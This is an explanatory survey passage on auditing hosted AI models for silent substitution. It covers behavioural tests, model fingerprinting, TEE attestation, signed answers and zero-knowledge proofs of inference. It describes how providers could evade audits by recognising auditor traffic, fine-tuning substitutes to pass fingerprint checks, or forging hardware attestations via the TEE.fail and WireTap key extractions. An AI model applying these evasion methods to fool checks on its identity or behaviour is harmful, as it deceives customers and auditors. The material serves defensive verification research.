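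The low false-alarm rates exclude ten other endpoints, which Mei and colleagues set aside because they served 4-bit weights, added a documented system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The test flagged the Qwen endpoint that added a system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. On long answers, five of the six excluded Gemma endpoints exceeded the 0.10 limit. A customer may well want to know about 4-bit weights, but cannot tell from a flag whether the provider compressed the right model or served the wrong one. The power figures are also somewhat idealised, because the genuine answers in each mixture came from a local copy in the default configuration.

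### The 2026 audits side by side

| Audit | Substitution tested | Size of one audit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Full | 250 requests | Over 99.5% correct verdicts, four claimed models | Counted in the verdicts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30% of requests | 80 requests | Average power 0.85 on 218 of 272 pairs | 0.017 |
| Mei and colleagues | 10% of requests | 200 requests | At least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings | At most 0.069 on 26 endpoints |
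| Lu and colleagues | A quarter of coding sessions, or 30% of calls | Six coding sessions plus probes | 71% to 100% | 5% allowed; 7.1% in one setting |

The rows measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Mei and colleagues did recalibrate the rank-based test and an older comparison test on their own legitimate configurations, and both tests had zero power against 10% substitution. Lu and colleagues found that their method averaged 0.992 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while no earlier method averaged above 0.77. But the group that ran each comparison had designed the method that did best, and neither group tested the other's method.

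CertClaim can audit closed models because it learns their normal behaviour from the developer's service, while API-TAIL requires the weights. CertClaim's guarantee on false alarms is also mathematical rather than empirical, but it covers only the configurations on the list, so it does not protect an honest provider that uses an unlisted one.

### How common substitution is

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) surveys shadow APIs, which resell access to commercial models. Zhang and colleagues report that about 45.8% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and that one sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. They also cite measurements showing silent downgrades, model switches and billing discrepancies at commercial gateways.

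The 45.8% is not a reliable fraud rate, because LLMmap, a widely used fingerprinting tool, wrongly flagged 14.6% of honest services in CertClaim's experiments even when they ran in the default configuration. A GPT-5 endpoint that matches a small model from another company is much harder to explain innocently.

Audits of openly released models have found that different providers' versions of the same model often behave differently, sometimes for innocent reasons. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, which its developers attribute to quantisation and differences in numerical software. Zhu and colleagues tested four commercial endpoints and found that two, both serving Llama, differed significantly from the reference. An older test also flagged a Mistral endpoint every time, until they noticed that the service was dropping a space at the start of each answer.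 With the space restored, the test flagged it only 21% of the time. Nobody has established how often such differences mean that a customer got a different model.

### Providers that expect an audit

A provider that can recognise auditors can send them the genuine model and everyone else a substitute. Requests for random digits are easy to recognise, and so are CertClaim's separate probe questions. Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that answered half of the probe questions with the genuine model. Detection of a 4-bit copy fell to 15%, and detection of a copy edited to preserve the original's behaviour fell to 10%. Substitutes that already behaved differently in the coding sessions, such as a smaller model from the same family, still failed every audit.

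The coding sessions can also reveal the auditor. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits built from invented tasks, while mistaking 1% of other traffic for audits. When the auditor used real software issues from projects other customers were working on, the classifier recognised at most 1.1% of audits, no better than guessing. CertClaim still distinguished every substitute from the genuine model on those real tasks, so an auditor loses little by using them.

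A provider that cannot recognise audits can substitute another model for a small, random share ρ of requests. At 5% substitution, API-TAIL's power with 200 requests ranged from 0.00 to 0.96, depending on the substitute. An auditor can raise the power by sending more requests, and the provider loses most of its saving at such low rates. Substituting a close relative of the named model works better for the provider, as the Qwen3.6 results show.

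A provider could also disguise the substitute. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, showed that a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works, and Mei and colleagues report no such test. A provider with the genuine weights could presumably run API-TAIL's scoring on each substituted answer and replace the improbable ones. That would reduce the saving, but scoring an answer usually takes less computation than generating it.

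Auditors can get stronger evidence if the provider cooperates, for example through attested serving or a keyed signal. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyed signal in which the auditor trains a small add-on for each model before launch. The add-on steers the model's published reasoning summaries towards a secret set of words, which the auditor later counts. But a provider that generates summaries and answers separately could produce a valid summary with the right model and the answer with another.

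### Whether one released model derives from another

Developers who publish their weights need to show that someone else's model derives from theirs even after fine-tuning has changed its files. Behavioural tests can help, but they must recognise the original despite later changes, whereas an audit must detect such changes. Zhu and colleagues point out that fingerprints have to survive fine-tuning, and cite earlier work in which fingerprinting failed to detect quantised substitutes.

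A developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret prompt. If a suspected copy gives the same answer, that is strong evidence of descent. Without a planted fingerprint, the developer has to rely on similarity between the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares the suspected copy's answers to many prompts with those of the alleged parent and a group of unrelated models. The null hypothesis is that the suspect resembles the alleged parent no more than it does the unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts and with no unrelated model on more than 450, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

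The result depends heavily on which unrelated models the tester uses for comparison. Two models that learned from much the same text, or from each other's answers, will often agree even if neither contains the other's weights. A tester whose comparison group lacks such models may wrongly accuse an independent developer of copying. Lightly modified copies also stay close to the original. When Lu and colleagues blended a model with up to 25% of its predecessor, CertClaim had great difficulty telling the blend from the original. This is a failure for an audit, which needs to detect the change, but the similarity helps someone trying to prove descent.

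Abilities learned from unpublished data can be convincing evidence that one model was copied from another, as a 2024 dispute showed. At the end of May, a team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that reads images. Users noticed that its code and structure closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had released earlier that month. The MiniCPM developers then showed that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on a collection of bamboo strips, and that it made the same mistakes as their model. They had scanned and labelled the strips themselves and had not published the data, so an independent team had no way to learn the characters. This ability worked as a fingerprint, although nobody had planted it as one. It also showed which model was the copy, which similarity alone cannot do. The two students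 apologised in early June, and the team withdrew the model.

### False claims of ownership

A forger can use the same kind of evidence to claim someone else's model. The forger downloads the victim's weights, types in a few strange prompts and records the answers, then claims to have planted those prompts and answers in an earlier model that the victim copied. Anyone who tries the prompts on the victim's model will get the same answers, because the forger collected them there. The scheme is flawed because a match shows only that the claimant knows how the model behaves.

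One defence is to require proof of timing. A developer can publish a hash of its secret prompts and answers before release, for example in a transparency log, and reveal them only in a dispute. A forger who starts from the victim's released model will have a later entry.

A developer can also use a hash to choose the answers. Suppose it writes ten prompts, hashes the whole list together with a secret key, and uses the result to pick each answer from a list of 256 words. It then trains the model to give those answers. An unrelated model would give any one of them about once in 256 tries, and all ten about once in 2⁸⁰. A forger could search for prompts whose required answers the victim's model already gives, but changing a single prompt changes all ten required answers, so the forger cannot collect matches one at a time. Miao and colleagues classify fingerprints that resist false claims as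 planted, and note that planted fingerprints need the model owner's cooperation, so outside auditors cannot add them later.

The forger can instead fine-tune a copy of the victim's weights, plant a valid fingerprint in it and present that copy as the original. If the victim planted a fingerprint too, it becomes clear which model came first, because the forger's copy will normally contain both fingerprints and the victim's model will contain only its own.

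## Hardware attestation and forged attestations

Customers cannot look inside a provider's machine, so they use behavioural tests to infer from the answers which model it is running. Some processors provide more direct evidence by running software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and signing an attestation of what that area contains.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as separating who runs the chip (a cloud company), who secures it (the chip maker) and who controls the data (the customer). On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company's administrators can read and change everything. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the protected software's memory with keys held in the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The processor also hashes the software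 it loads, which is called measuring it.

Intel's older design, SGX, protects single programs. Its newer design, TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Intel TDX keeps the hash of the VM's initial contents in one register and uses four more for whatever the VM loads later, such as the operating system. Software cannot overwrite those four registers. It can only extend them:

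new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a VM that has loaded a malicious component cannot remove the trace afterwards.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation lets a verifier check these measurements over the internet. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes the steps for Intel TDX.

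1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the VM.
2. The VM puts the nonce, or a hash that includes it, into a 64-byte field that Intel leaves free for the VM's own use.
3. The processor produces a report containing that field, the measurements and the version numbers of its own security software.
4. A small Intel program on the same server checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.
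5. The verifier follows the signatures back to Intel. The attestation key signed the quote, the server's certification key signed the attestation key, and Intel issued a certificate for the certification key.
6. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the security software is current, and that the measurements equal the values it expects.

The nonce prevents replay, the reuse of a genuine signed message at a time or place its signer did not intend. Without it, a provider could save Monday's quote, change the software overnight and present the old quote on Tuesday.

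A fresh quote still does not show that the verifier is talking to the VM that produced it. A dishonest provider could forward the nonce to an honest VM and handle the conversation on another machine. To prevent this, the VM can generate a key pair at startup and put H(nonce ‖ K) in the free field, where K is the public key. The verifier then encrypts its messages to K, and only the attested VM can read them.

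### Adding the graphics processor and the weights

Large models do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs), outside the memory that the main processor protects. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) that NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, sets up an encrypted connection with the driver inside the VM, and signs its own attestation report.

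The verifier now has two reports to check. Intel offers a service that collects independent evidence for the VM and the GPU, checks the VM's Intel quote and forwards the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service. But two valid reports do not prove that the VM and the GPU are connected to each other, and forgers have exploited this.

The weights need a further step because the VM loads them as data after it starts. The startup program can hash the weight files, compare the digests with the developer's signed manifest M, and include the manifest's hash in the quote, for example by putting H(nonce ‖ K ‖ H(M)) in the free field. A verifier who has the manifest can recompute this value. The developer's signature ties the model's name to the digests, and the quote ties the digests to a running machine. The quote therefore provides the hardware link that Sharif's chain of records needed.

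The processor does not check what the software writes in the free field. A startup program could hash the advertised model, then load a smaller one, and the quote would still contain the advertised model's hash. The verifier could detect this only from the startup program's measurement, which would differ from that of a program that loads the model it hashed.

### What a quote leaves out

A verifier learns little from a measurement without knowing which software produces it. Chutes, a company that sells GPU computing, points out that a measurement is useful only to someone who can independently work out what it should be. This normally requires published source code and a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file.

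The large cloud companies do not yet provide this for all the software involved, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential VMs and signs the firmware's measurements, but does not publish the source code. Customers can therefore confirm that the firmware is Google's, but would have to reverse engineer it to see what it does. Microsoft has published the source of the layer it places beneath its customers' systems, but customers cannot verify that the running copy was built from that source.

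Even when the source code is known, somebody has to read it, because a quote identifies the software but doesn't show how it behaves. A program that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model elsewhere gets the same kind of quote as a program that sends none. Measured software can also accept unmeasured instructions. In an attack called BadAML, the server's owner supplies tables that normally describe the hardware, and the VM's operating system runs code contained in them. That code can alter the VM's private memory. Intel's design can measure these tables, but the Ritual engineer found that Google published no signed values to compare them with.

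A quote also omits the machine's physical location. Flashbots, a research company that runs TEE-based services for the Ethereum blockchain, notes that an attestation looks the same whether it comes from a large cloud company's data centre or a garage. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can download Google's published firmware, run it on their own Intel server and obtain an attestation just like one from Google's cloud, because nothing in it identifies Google as the machine's operator.

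### WireTap and TEE.fail

A server's location matters because anyone who can open the server can attack the keys inside it. Researchers showed this twice in the autumn of 2025, with WireTap and then with TEE.fail. Both attacks used a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The attackers also needed control of the server's operating system, which its owner already has.

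*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces the weakness to the deterministic memory encryption in server processors. Writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer cannot read a value directly but can recognise when it recurs, and the pattern of recurrences during a signing operation can reveal the signing key. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, but Intel changed the encryption method to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

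| | Systems affected | What the attackers obtained | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, disclosed September 30, 2025 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel attestation signing key | Under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail, disclosed October 28, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Intel certification key | About 15 minutes |
| TEE.fail, AMD part | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 servers | Signing keys of software inside a VM, but no AMD attestation key | Not given |
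| TEE.fail, NVIDIA part | NVIDIA GPU attestation | A valid report from another computer's GPU | Not given |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, and WireTap cost about the same. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 that also covers Battering RAM, a related attack on DDR4 servers.

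The Intel result is the most damaging for authentication. Chuang and colleagues took the certification key from a server that Intel's checks rated fully up to date and used it to certify an attestation key they had made. With that attestation key they could sign a quote containing any measurements, and one quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The forged quotes need not come from the server the key was taken from. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press report of October 2025, notes that even a computer with another company's processor could pass as an Intel TEE.

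Chuang and colleagues did not need to steal a key to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation. NVIDIA's reports were not bound to a particular VM, so the attackers replayed a genuine report from a different computer alongside an Intel quote they had forged with a key exposed by a hardware flaw. They then ran a language model chat interface that passed NVIDIA's attestation with no TEE protection. An operator using this method could read customers' prompts and answer with any model.

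Prem, an AI company, tells customers that successful attestation gives them "mathematical proof — not a promise" that the expected code is running on genuine hardware. The mathematics verifies the signatures, but the conclusion about the hardware also depends on no one having extracted a key, which is a matter of physical security.

The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is weak reassurance, since a well-made forged quote gives a verifier no reason to investigate.

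### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel has also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update, so those chips will remain vulnerable. Software changes can help programs hide their secrets, though the researchers expect these changes to add substantial overhead.

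The position is reasonable for a company that rents a confidential VM directly from a large cloud provider. Its likely attackers are other tenants, intruders who have taken over the server's software, and dishonest administrators working remotely, none of whom can attach a device to the memory. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An insider could in principle do the work in 15 minutes, but would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live server and get the data out unnoticed.

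The customer must still trust the cloud company, which owns the building and employs the guards. Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware verification at Google, argues that this is inevitable. In remarks that the Ritual engineer quotes, she calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, and says that a provider caught stealing from its customers would destroy its own business. That is a good argument about large cloud companies, which have a great deal to lose, but it barely applies to a small reseller.

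Someone who buys answers from an AI service is more exposed to forged attestations than someone who rents a server, because the service chooses where its software runs. An operator that claims to use a major cloud could buy one Intel server, extract its attestation key, and use the key to sign quotes for software running anywhere. The cloud company's physical security wouldn't prevent this, because the key would come from a server outside its data centers. A customer who checks only for a valid Intel signature and the right measurements would accept the forged quotes.

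The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is unworkable for a network that anyone may join by presenting a valid attestation. Such networks use TEEs so that participants need not trust each machine's owner, who has unlimited physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator in BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without detection. They also obtained the master key of Secret, a privacy-focused blockchain with a market value of about $57 million, by attacking the software directly, so protecting Intel's keys alone would not have prevented the breach.

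The WireTap paper recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary participants join as trusted nodes. The Ritual engineer reports that every network that publicly responded to the attacks either added admission controls or already had them. Intel and AMD had accurately described the limits of their products, but many of these networks had relied on the products beyond those limits.

Where correct results matter more than secrecy, a network can also run the same job on several operators' machines and compare the outputs. One honest operator is enough to expose a discrepancy. Comparing outputs is harder for language models because honest providers' answers differ so much.

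### Binding a machine to a data centre

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, use the term Proof of Cloud for a cryptographic proof that protected software is running on hardware in a known provider's facility. The proof gives the verifier a reason to believe that attackers cannot physically reach the machine, but it does not stop physical attacks.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a version called data center execution assurance. It relies on a second chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which many servers already contain. The TPM records hashes of the software that starts the machine. One form of the method is for customers who rent a whole physical server.

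1. The cloud company certifies the TPM, so a signature traceable to that chip identifies a machine in its data centre.
2. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware, the software that runs the VMs, and a software copy of the TPM that serves each VM.
3. The software TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match an approved state.
4. The VM includes a hash of that key's public half in its Intel quote.
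5. The verifier checks both chains of signatures, the nonce, and the measurements that appear in both records.

The fourth step addresses mix-and-match attacks, in which the operator combines genuine evidence from two machines. The NVIDIA forgery worked the same way, and tying the GPU report to one VM would have prevented it.

Rezabek and colleagues measured the delay by repeating each operation 500 times. On Google's cloud, the software TPM took about 0.3 seconds to sign, the Intel quote 0.05 seconds and the comparison 0.2 seconds, roughly 0.6 seconds in total. The components of the stronger, whole-server version were slower. The hardware TPM took about 0.55 seconds and the Intel quote 1.1 seconds on a local machine. With the comparison, that adds up to nearly 1.9 seconds if the steps run one after another. The two signatures can run in parallel, and a verifier needs them only once per session,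 so either delay is tolerable.

These experiments measured speed. The security claim is supported by a mathematical proof that an attacker who controls all the server's software cannot make the attestation evidence appear to come from another location. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot forge the chips' signatures, but TEE.fail breaks that assumption for anyone who owns one vulnerable server. That person could apparently rent a genuine cloud machine, obtain valid TPM signatures from it, and attach an Intel quote that they forged using their own server and that contains the right key hash. To catch this, the verifier would also have to check that the processor identified in the Intel quote belongs to the cloud company. Rezabek and colleagues mention lists of processor identifiers as a possible variant, but the basic protocol does not require them.

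Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement provides such a check. The cloud company signs a statement that the processor with a given identifier belongs to its fleet, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the quote. A key stolen from a server in a garage would come with an identifier that no cloud company had endorsed. The method does not examine the software that runs the VMs, but data center execution assurance does, so the two complement each other. Intel has published the specification, but in the first half of 2026 the Ritual engineer found that the tools to use it were not yet available.

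What a verifier can learn about location therefore depends on the provider. The table follows the Ritual engineer's survey.

| Provider | Provider's signature on the VM's location | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | The Intel quote measures Microsoft's layer rather than the customer's system |
| Amazon's Nitro | Yes, as part of the attestation | No memory encryption, and Amazon is the only root of trust |
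| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential VMs | No | Google was reportedly working on it |
| Independent hosts such as OVH | No | They would need to adopt Intel's endorsement or something similar |

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that Google certifies the software TPMs in its cloud. However, the ordinary check of an Intel quote does not involve these TPMs. Data center execution assurance would connect the TPM certification to the quote check.

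If a provider will not sign anything, people can vouch for the machine instead. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to verify that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. This spreads trust beyond the cloud company's signature, but someone has to check every processor. The Ritual engineer also found that outsiders could not yet query the alliance's planned public register. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter measure, in which users accept only specific processors they know are in secure places.

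All these methods depend on records that can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a compromised or complicit data centre operator who removes an endorsed server from the building. The server keeps its valid identifier and can keep producing acceptable proofs from anywhere until the endorsement expires or the provider corrects its inventory. An honest owner who suspects that keys have been stolen can reset the processor to its factory state, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless, but a dishonest owner has no reason to do this.

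## Signing a model's answers and proving how they were computed

Anyone can type a paragraph and say that an AI model wrote it. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT* that the usual evidence for such a claim is weak. A forger can easily fake a screenshot or edit an exported text file. A share link on the provider's own site often shows what the server currently stores, which may differ from what the user shared.

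Courts already see AI conversations used as evidence. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's queries to ChatGPT to infer intent. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* submitted whole conversations as evidence that the products were defective. Xing and colleagues note that such evidence depends on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody has altered the provider's logs. In the two civil cases, the provider is the defendant.

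### The fields of a signed answer

A provider could prevent much of this by signing every answer. Let id be the model's identifier, x the prompt, y the answer, t the time and n a nonce (a one-time random number). The provider sends, along with the answer,

σ = Sign(sk, (id, H(x), H(y), t, n)).

A verifier hashes the prompt and the answer, then checks σ with the provider's public key. The last record in Sharif's chain has this form, with extra fields for the hash of the weights and a sequence number, and each field prevents a different kind of forgery.

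| Field left out | What a forger can do |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Present an answer from the provider's cheapest model as the work of its best one |
| Hash of the prompt | Ask for a villain's speech, then show the speech as the reply to "What do you think of people?" |
| Hash of the answer | Attach the signature to any text |
| Time | Present a two-year-old answer as current |
| Random number | Resend a signed answer to another customer who asks the same question, for as long as verifiers accept its time |

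Sharif recommends that verifiers reject any answer that is more than 300 seconds old or repeats a random number they have already seen. These rules suit a program that uses answers as they arrive. A court examining an answer a year later cannot apply the time limit, and it may have trouble finding the key. Under the draft, providers remove old keys from their public list after a grace period of about 30 days and archive them, so the court would have to ask the provider for the key.

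Partial quotation is harder to handle. If the signature covers the hash of the whole answer, nobody can check an excerpt without the rest. If the provider signed each sentence separately, a forger could quote a claim and drop the preceding sentence, "Here is what a conspiracy theorist would claim." Because long answers reach the customer in pieces, Sharif's draft allows a provider to sign along the way with a running hash, for example hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ pieceᵢ). A signature on hᵢ covers everything through that piece, so a forger cannot cut the beginning or the middle but can still end the answer early and leave out a later caveat. The final signature therefore needs a mark showing that the answer ended there.

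The prompt hash must also cover everything the customer sent, including earlier turns. Most models will repeat a harmless-looking sentence on request, so almost anyone can get a valid signature on it. This is the second route of forgery, in which an honest signer is led to sign something false. Sharif's draft relies on rate limits and the prompt hash to limit this, but the hash helps only if the verifier requires the prompt.

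A user can also press "regenerate" until the model gives the answer the user wants. In the system Xing and colleagues propose, each question-answer pair contains the hash of the previous pair, and a regenerated answer starts a new branch. A Merkle tree combines every branch of the account's conversations into one root, which the user and the server both sign. An auditor with access to the account could then find the discarded attempts, though a user could make those attempts from a second account. The signatures and hashes added 0.9% to the storage for 21 KB of text.

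Companies that relay requests between customers and providers often reorder fields or change the spacing, so a signature over the exact bytes would fail even when the relay is honest. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes signing only the parts of an answer that make an agent act, such as the names and arguments of the programs it should run. A relay then cannot turn a harmless command into a harmful one, but it can still rewrite the prose, so the design doesn't prevent forged quotations.

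### Reasons to believe the model's name

A signed answer proves which model the provider named. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing answers that pass through several companies, notes that such signatures do not show whether the answer is true, which weights the provider used, or whether it added hidden prompts.

A signature is still useful because it gives the customer signed evidence of a false statement if a behavioural audit later shows that the provider substituted another model. Attested hardware and a mathematical proof of the computation give stronger grounds for believing the stated model name. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VET Your Agent* that inference (running the model to produce an answer) takes 1 to 1.3 times as long on attested hardware as it ordinarily does.

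| Ground for believing the name | What the verifier trusts | How a false name could still pass | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The provider | The provider lies | Almost nothing |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker and whoever guards the server | Someone extracts a key from a chip | Up to 1.3 times ordinary inference |
| Proof of the computation | The mathematics and the checking software | The software has a flaw, or the provider committed to the wrong weights | About 40 to 95 times in two leading systems of late 2026 |

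### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that can show a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Two systems published in November 2026 can prove that a large language model's answers were computed correctly. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights, while the system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does not. Both follow the same basic steps.

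1. The developer hashes the weights into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. This is the commitment, and changing any weight would change it.
2. The developer rewrites the model as equations over whole numbers.
3. For each request, the provider runs the model, records the intermediate results, commits to them, and proves that they satisfy the equations with the committed weights.
4. The customer checks the proof against the root, the prompt and the answer, without needing the weights.

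The third step is the difficult one. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers pairwise and adding up the products, and the *sumcheck* protocol lets a verifier check such a total without doing the addition. Suppose the lists are (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), and the provider claims a total of 70. If we number the positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary and call the two digits x₁ and x₂, the lists are given by the formulas a = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and b = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂. These formulas also have values when x₁ and x₂ are numbers other than 0 and 1.

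1. The provider adds up a·b over both values of x₂, leaving x₁ as an unknown X, and sends the result: s₁(X) = 17 + 28X + 8X². The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and computes s₁(3) = 173.
3. The provider sets x₁ = 3 and sends s₂(X) = 77 + 18X + X². The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173, picks another random number, say 5, and computes s₂(5) = 192.
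4. The verifier asks for a and b at the point (3, 5). They are 12 and 16, and 12 × 16 = 192.

The provider must also prove that the values 12 and 16 agree with its commitments. A provider that claimed 71 would have to send a false s₁. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so the false claim would go undetected only if the verifier picked one of them. Sable draws the verifier's points from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers. A sum with a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

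If the verifier picks the random numbers in a live exchange, nobody else can trust the result, because outsiders can't tell whether the provider knew the numbers in advance, which would let it cheat. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the provider generates each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. A proof needs this transform to serve as evidence in a dispute, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested a public release of zkLLM, an earlier system, that runs without it.

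Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve masks the values that would reveal the weights, but each commitment also works for only a limited number of requests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.

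Some other systems depend on public parameters that someone derives from a secret number, and whoever keeps that number can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves selected layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters, generated its public parameters locally and warns that they are suitable only for measuring the proof system's performance. Sable and FlashProve avoid this problem by building their commitments from hash functions.

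A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but someone still has to check that the commitment belongs to the model the provider names. A provider could commit to a small model, publish the root under the name of its best model, and keep producing valid proofs. If Sable's weights are open, anyone can recompute its root from the published files. If they are closed, outsiders depend on someone who has examined the committed model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, describes considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, because an auditor or user could then tell whether it is the version that third parties evaluated.

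### Rounding, tables and random choices

Ordinary servers calculate with rounded decimals. The result can change with the software, the number of requests in a batch or the order of additions, and one different word changes the rest of the answer. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which does not behave exactly like the original. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The practical loss can still be small, as whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

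Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagrees with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match at every position. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider therefore cannot just add strict proofs to its existing service. It has to serve the whole-number model or use a looser rule that accepts some second choices. The looser rule gives a forger some freedom over the wording.

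*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to avoid this problem by proving answers from unmodified servers, including random sampling. The evidence is thin so far. The work comes from one independent researcher, whose proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

The provers calculate with remainders after division by a prime, so large numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. An equation can therefore hold for the remainders but be false for the original numbers, and a cheating provider could exploit this. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum of products in a language model can reach 2²⁹, or about 537 million. Solberg therefore sets a limit on every quantity so that neither side of any equation can wrap.

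Between the multiplications, a model applies non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities using exponentials and a division. Provers replace these with tables of inputs and correct outputs, and prove that every pair they used is in the table. If fᵢ are the pairs used, tⱼ the rows of the table and mⱼ the number of times the provider used row j, then at a random number α

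Σᵢ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

A false pair adds a fraction to the left side that nothing on the right can match, unless the pair is used exactly p times, since p copies of anything add up to zero on the clock. This is a danger at scale, because proving 16,384 tokens takes Sable about 700 billion lookups. Solberg prevents it by splitting the lookups into groups of about a billion, each with its own counts.

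A dishonest provider can also manipulate the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1. The server draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" below 0.6, "no" from 0.6 to 0.9 and "maybe" above that. A provider that chooses the number can produce any of the three answers and still prove the calculation correct. Sable derives the number from a nonce that the customer supplies, and its proof covers the draw. But if the model is open, a customer could privately try thousands of nonces until one produces an embarrassing answer, then submit that nonce and receive a genuine proof. Combining random numbers from the provider and the customer, each fixed before the other is revealed, would prevent both kinds of manipulation.

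FlashProve does not check the random draw. By default, it proves only that a single token is the model's first choice after the preceding text. An optional, looser rule covers every token of a reply but accepts some tokens that are not the first choice. Solberg also points out that FlashProve does not check where an answer ends, so a provider can cut an answer short and it will still pass.

### What a proof costs

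| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one graphics processor | 135 MiB | 19 s on one processor core | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token), 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request in batches of 24, on one graphics processor | 19 MB | 17 to 21 s | Yes |
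| zkLLM, measured in 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Jolt Atlas | A GPT with 250,000 parameters | 14 s on a laptop | Not given | 0.5 s | Yes |

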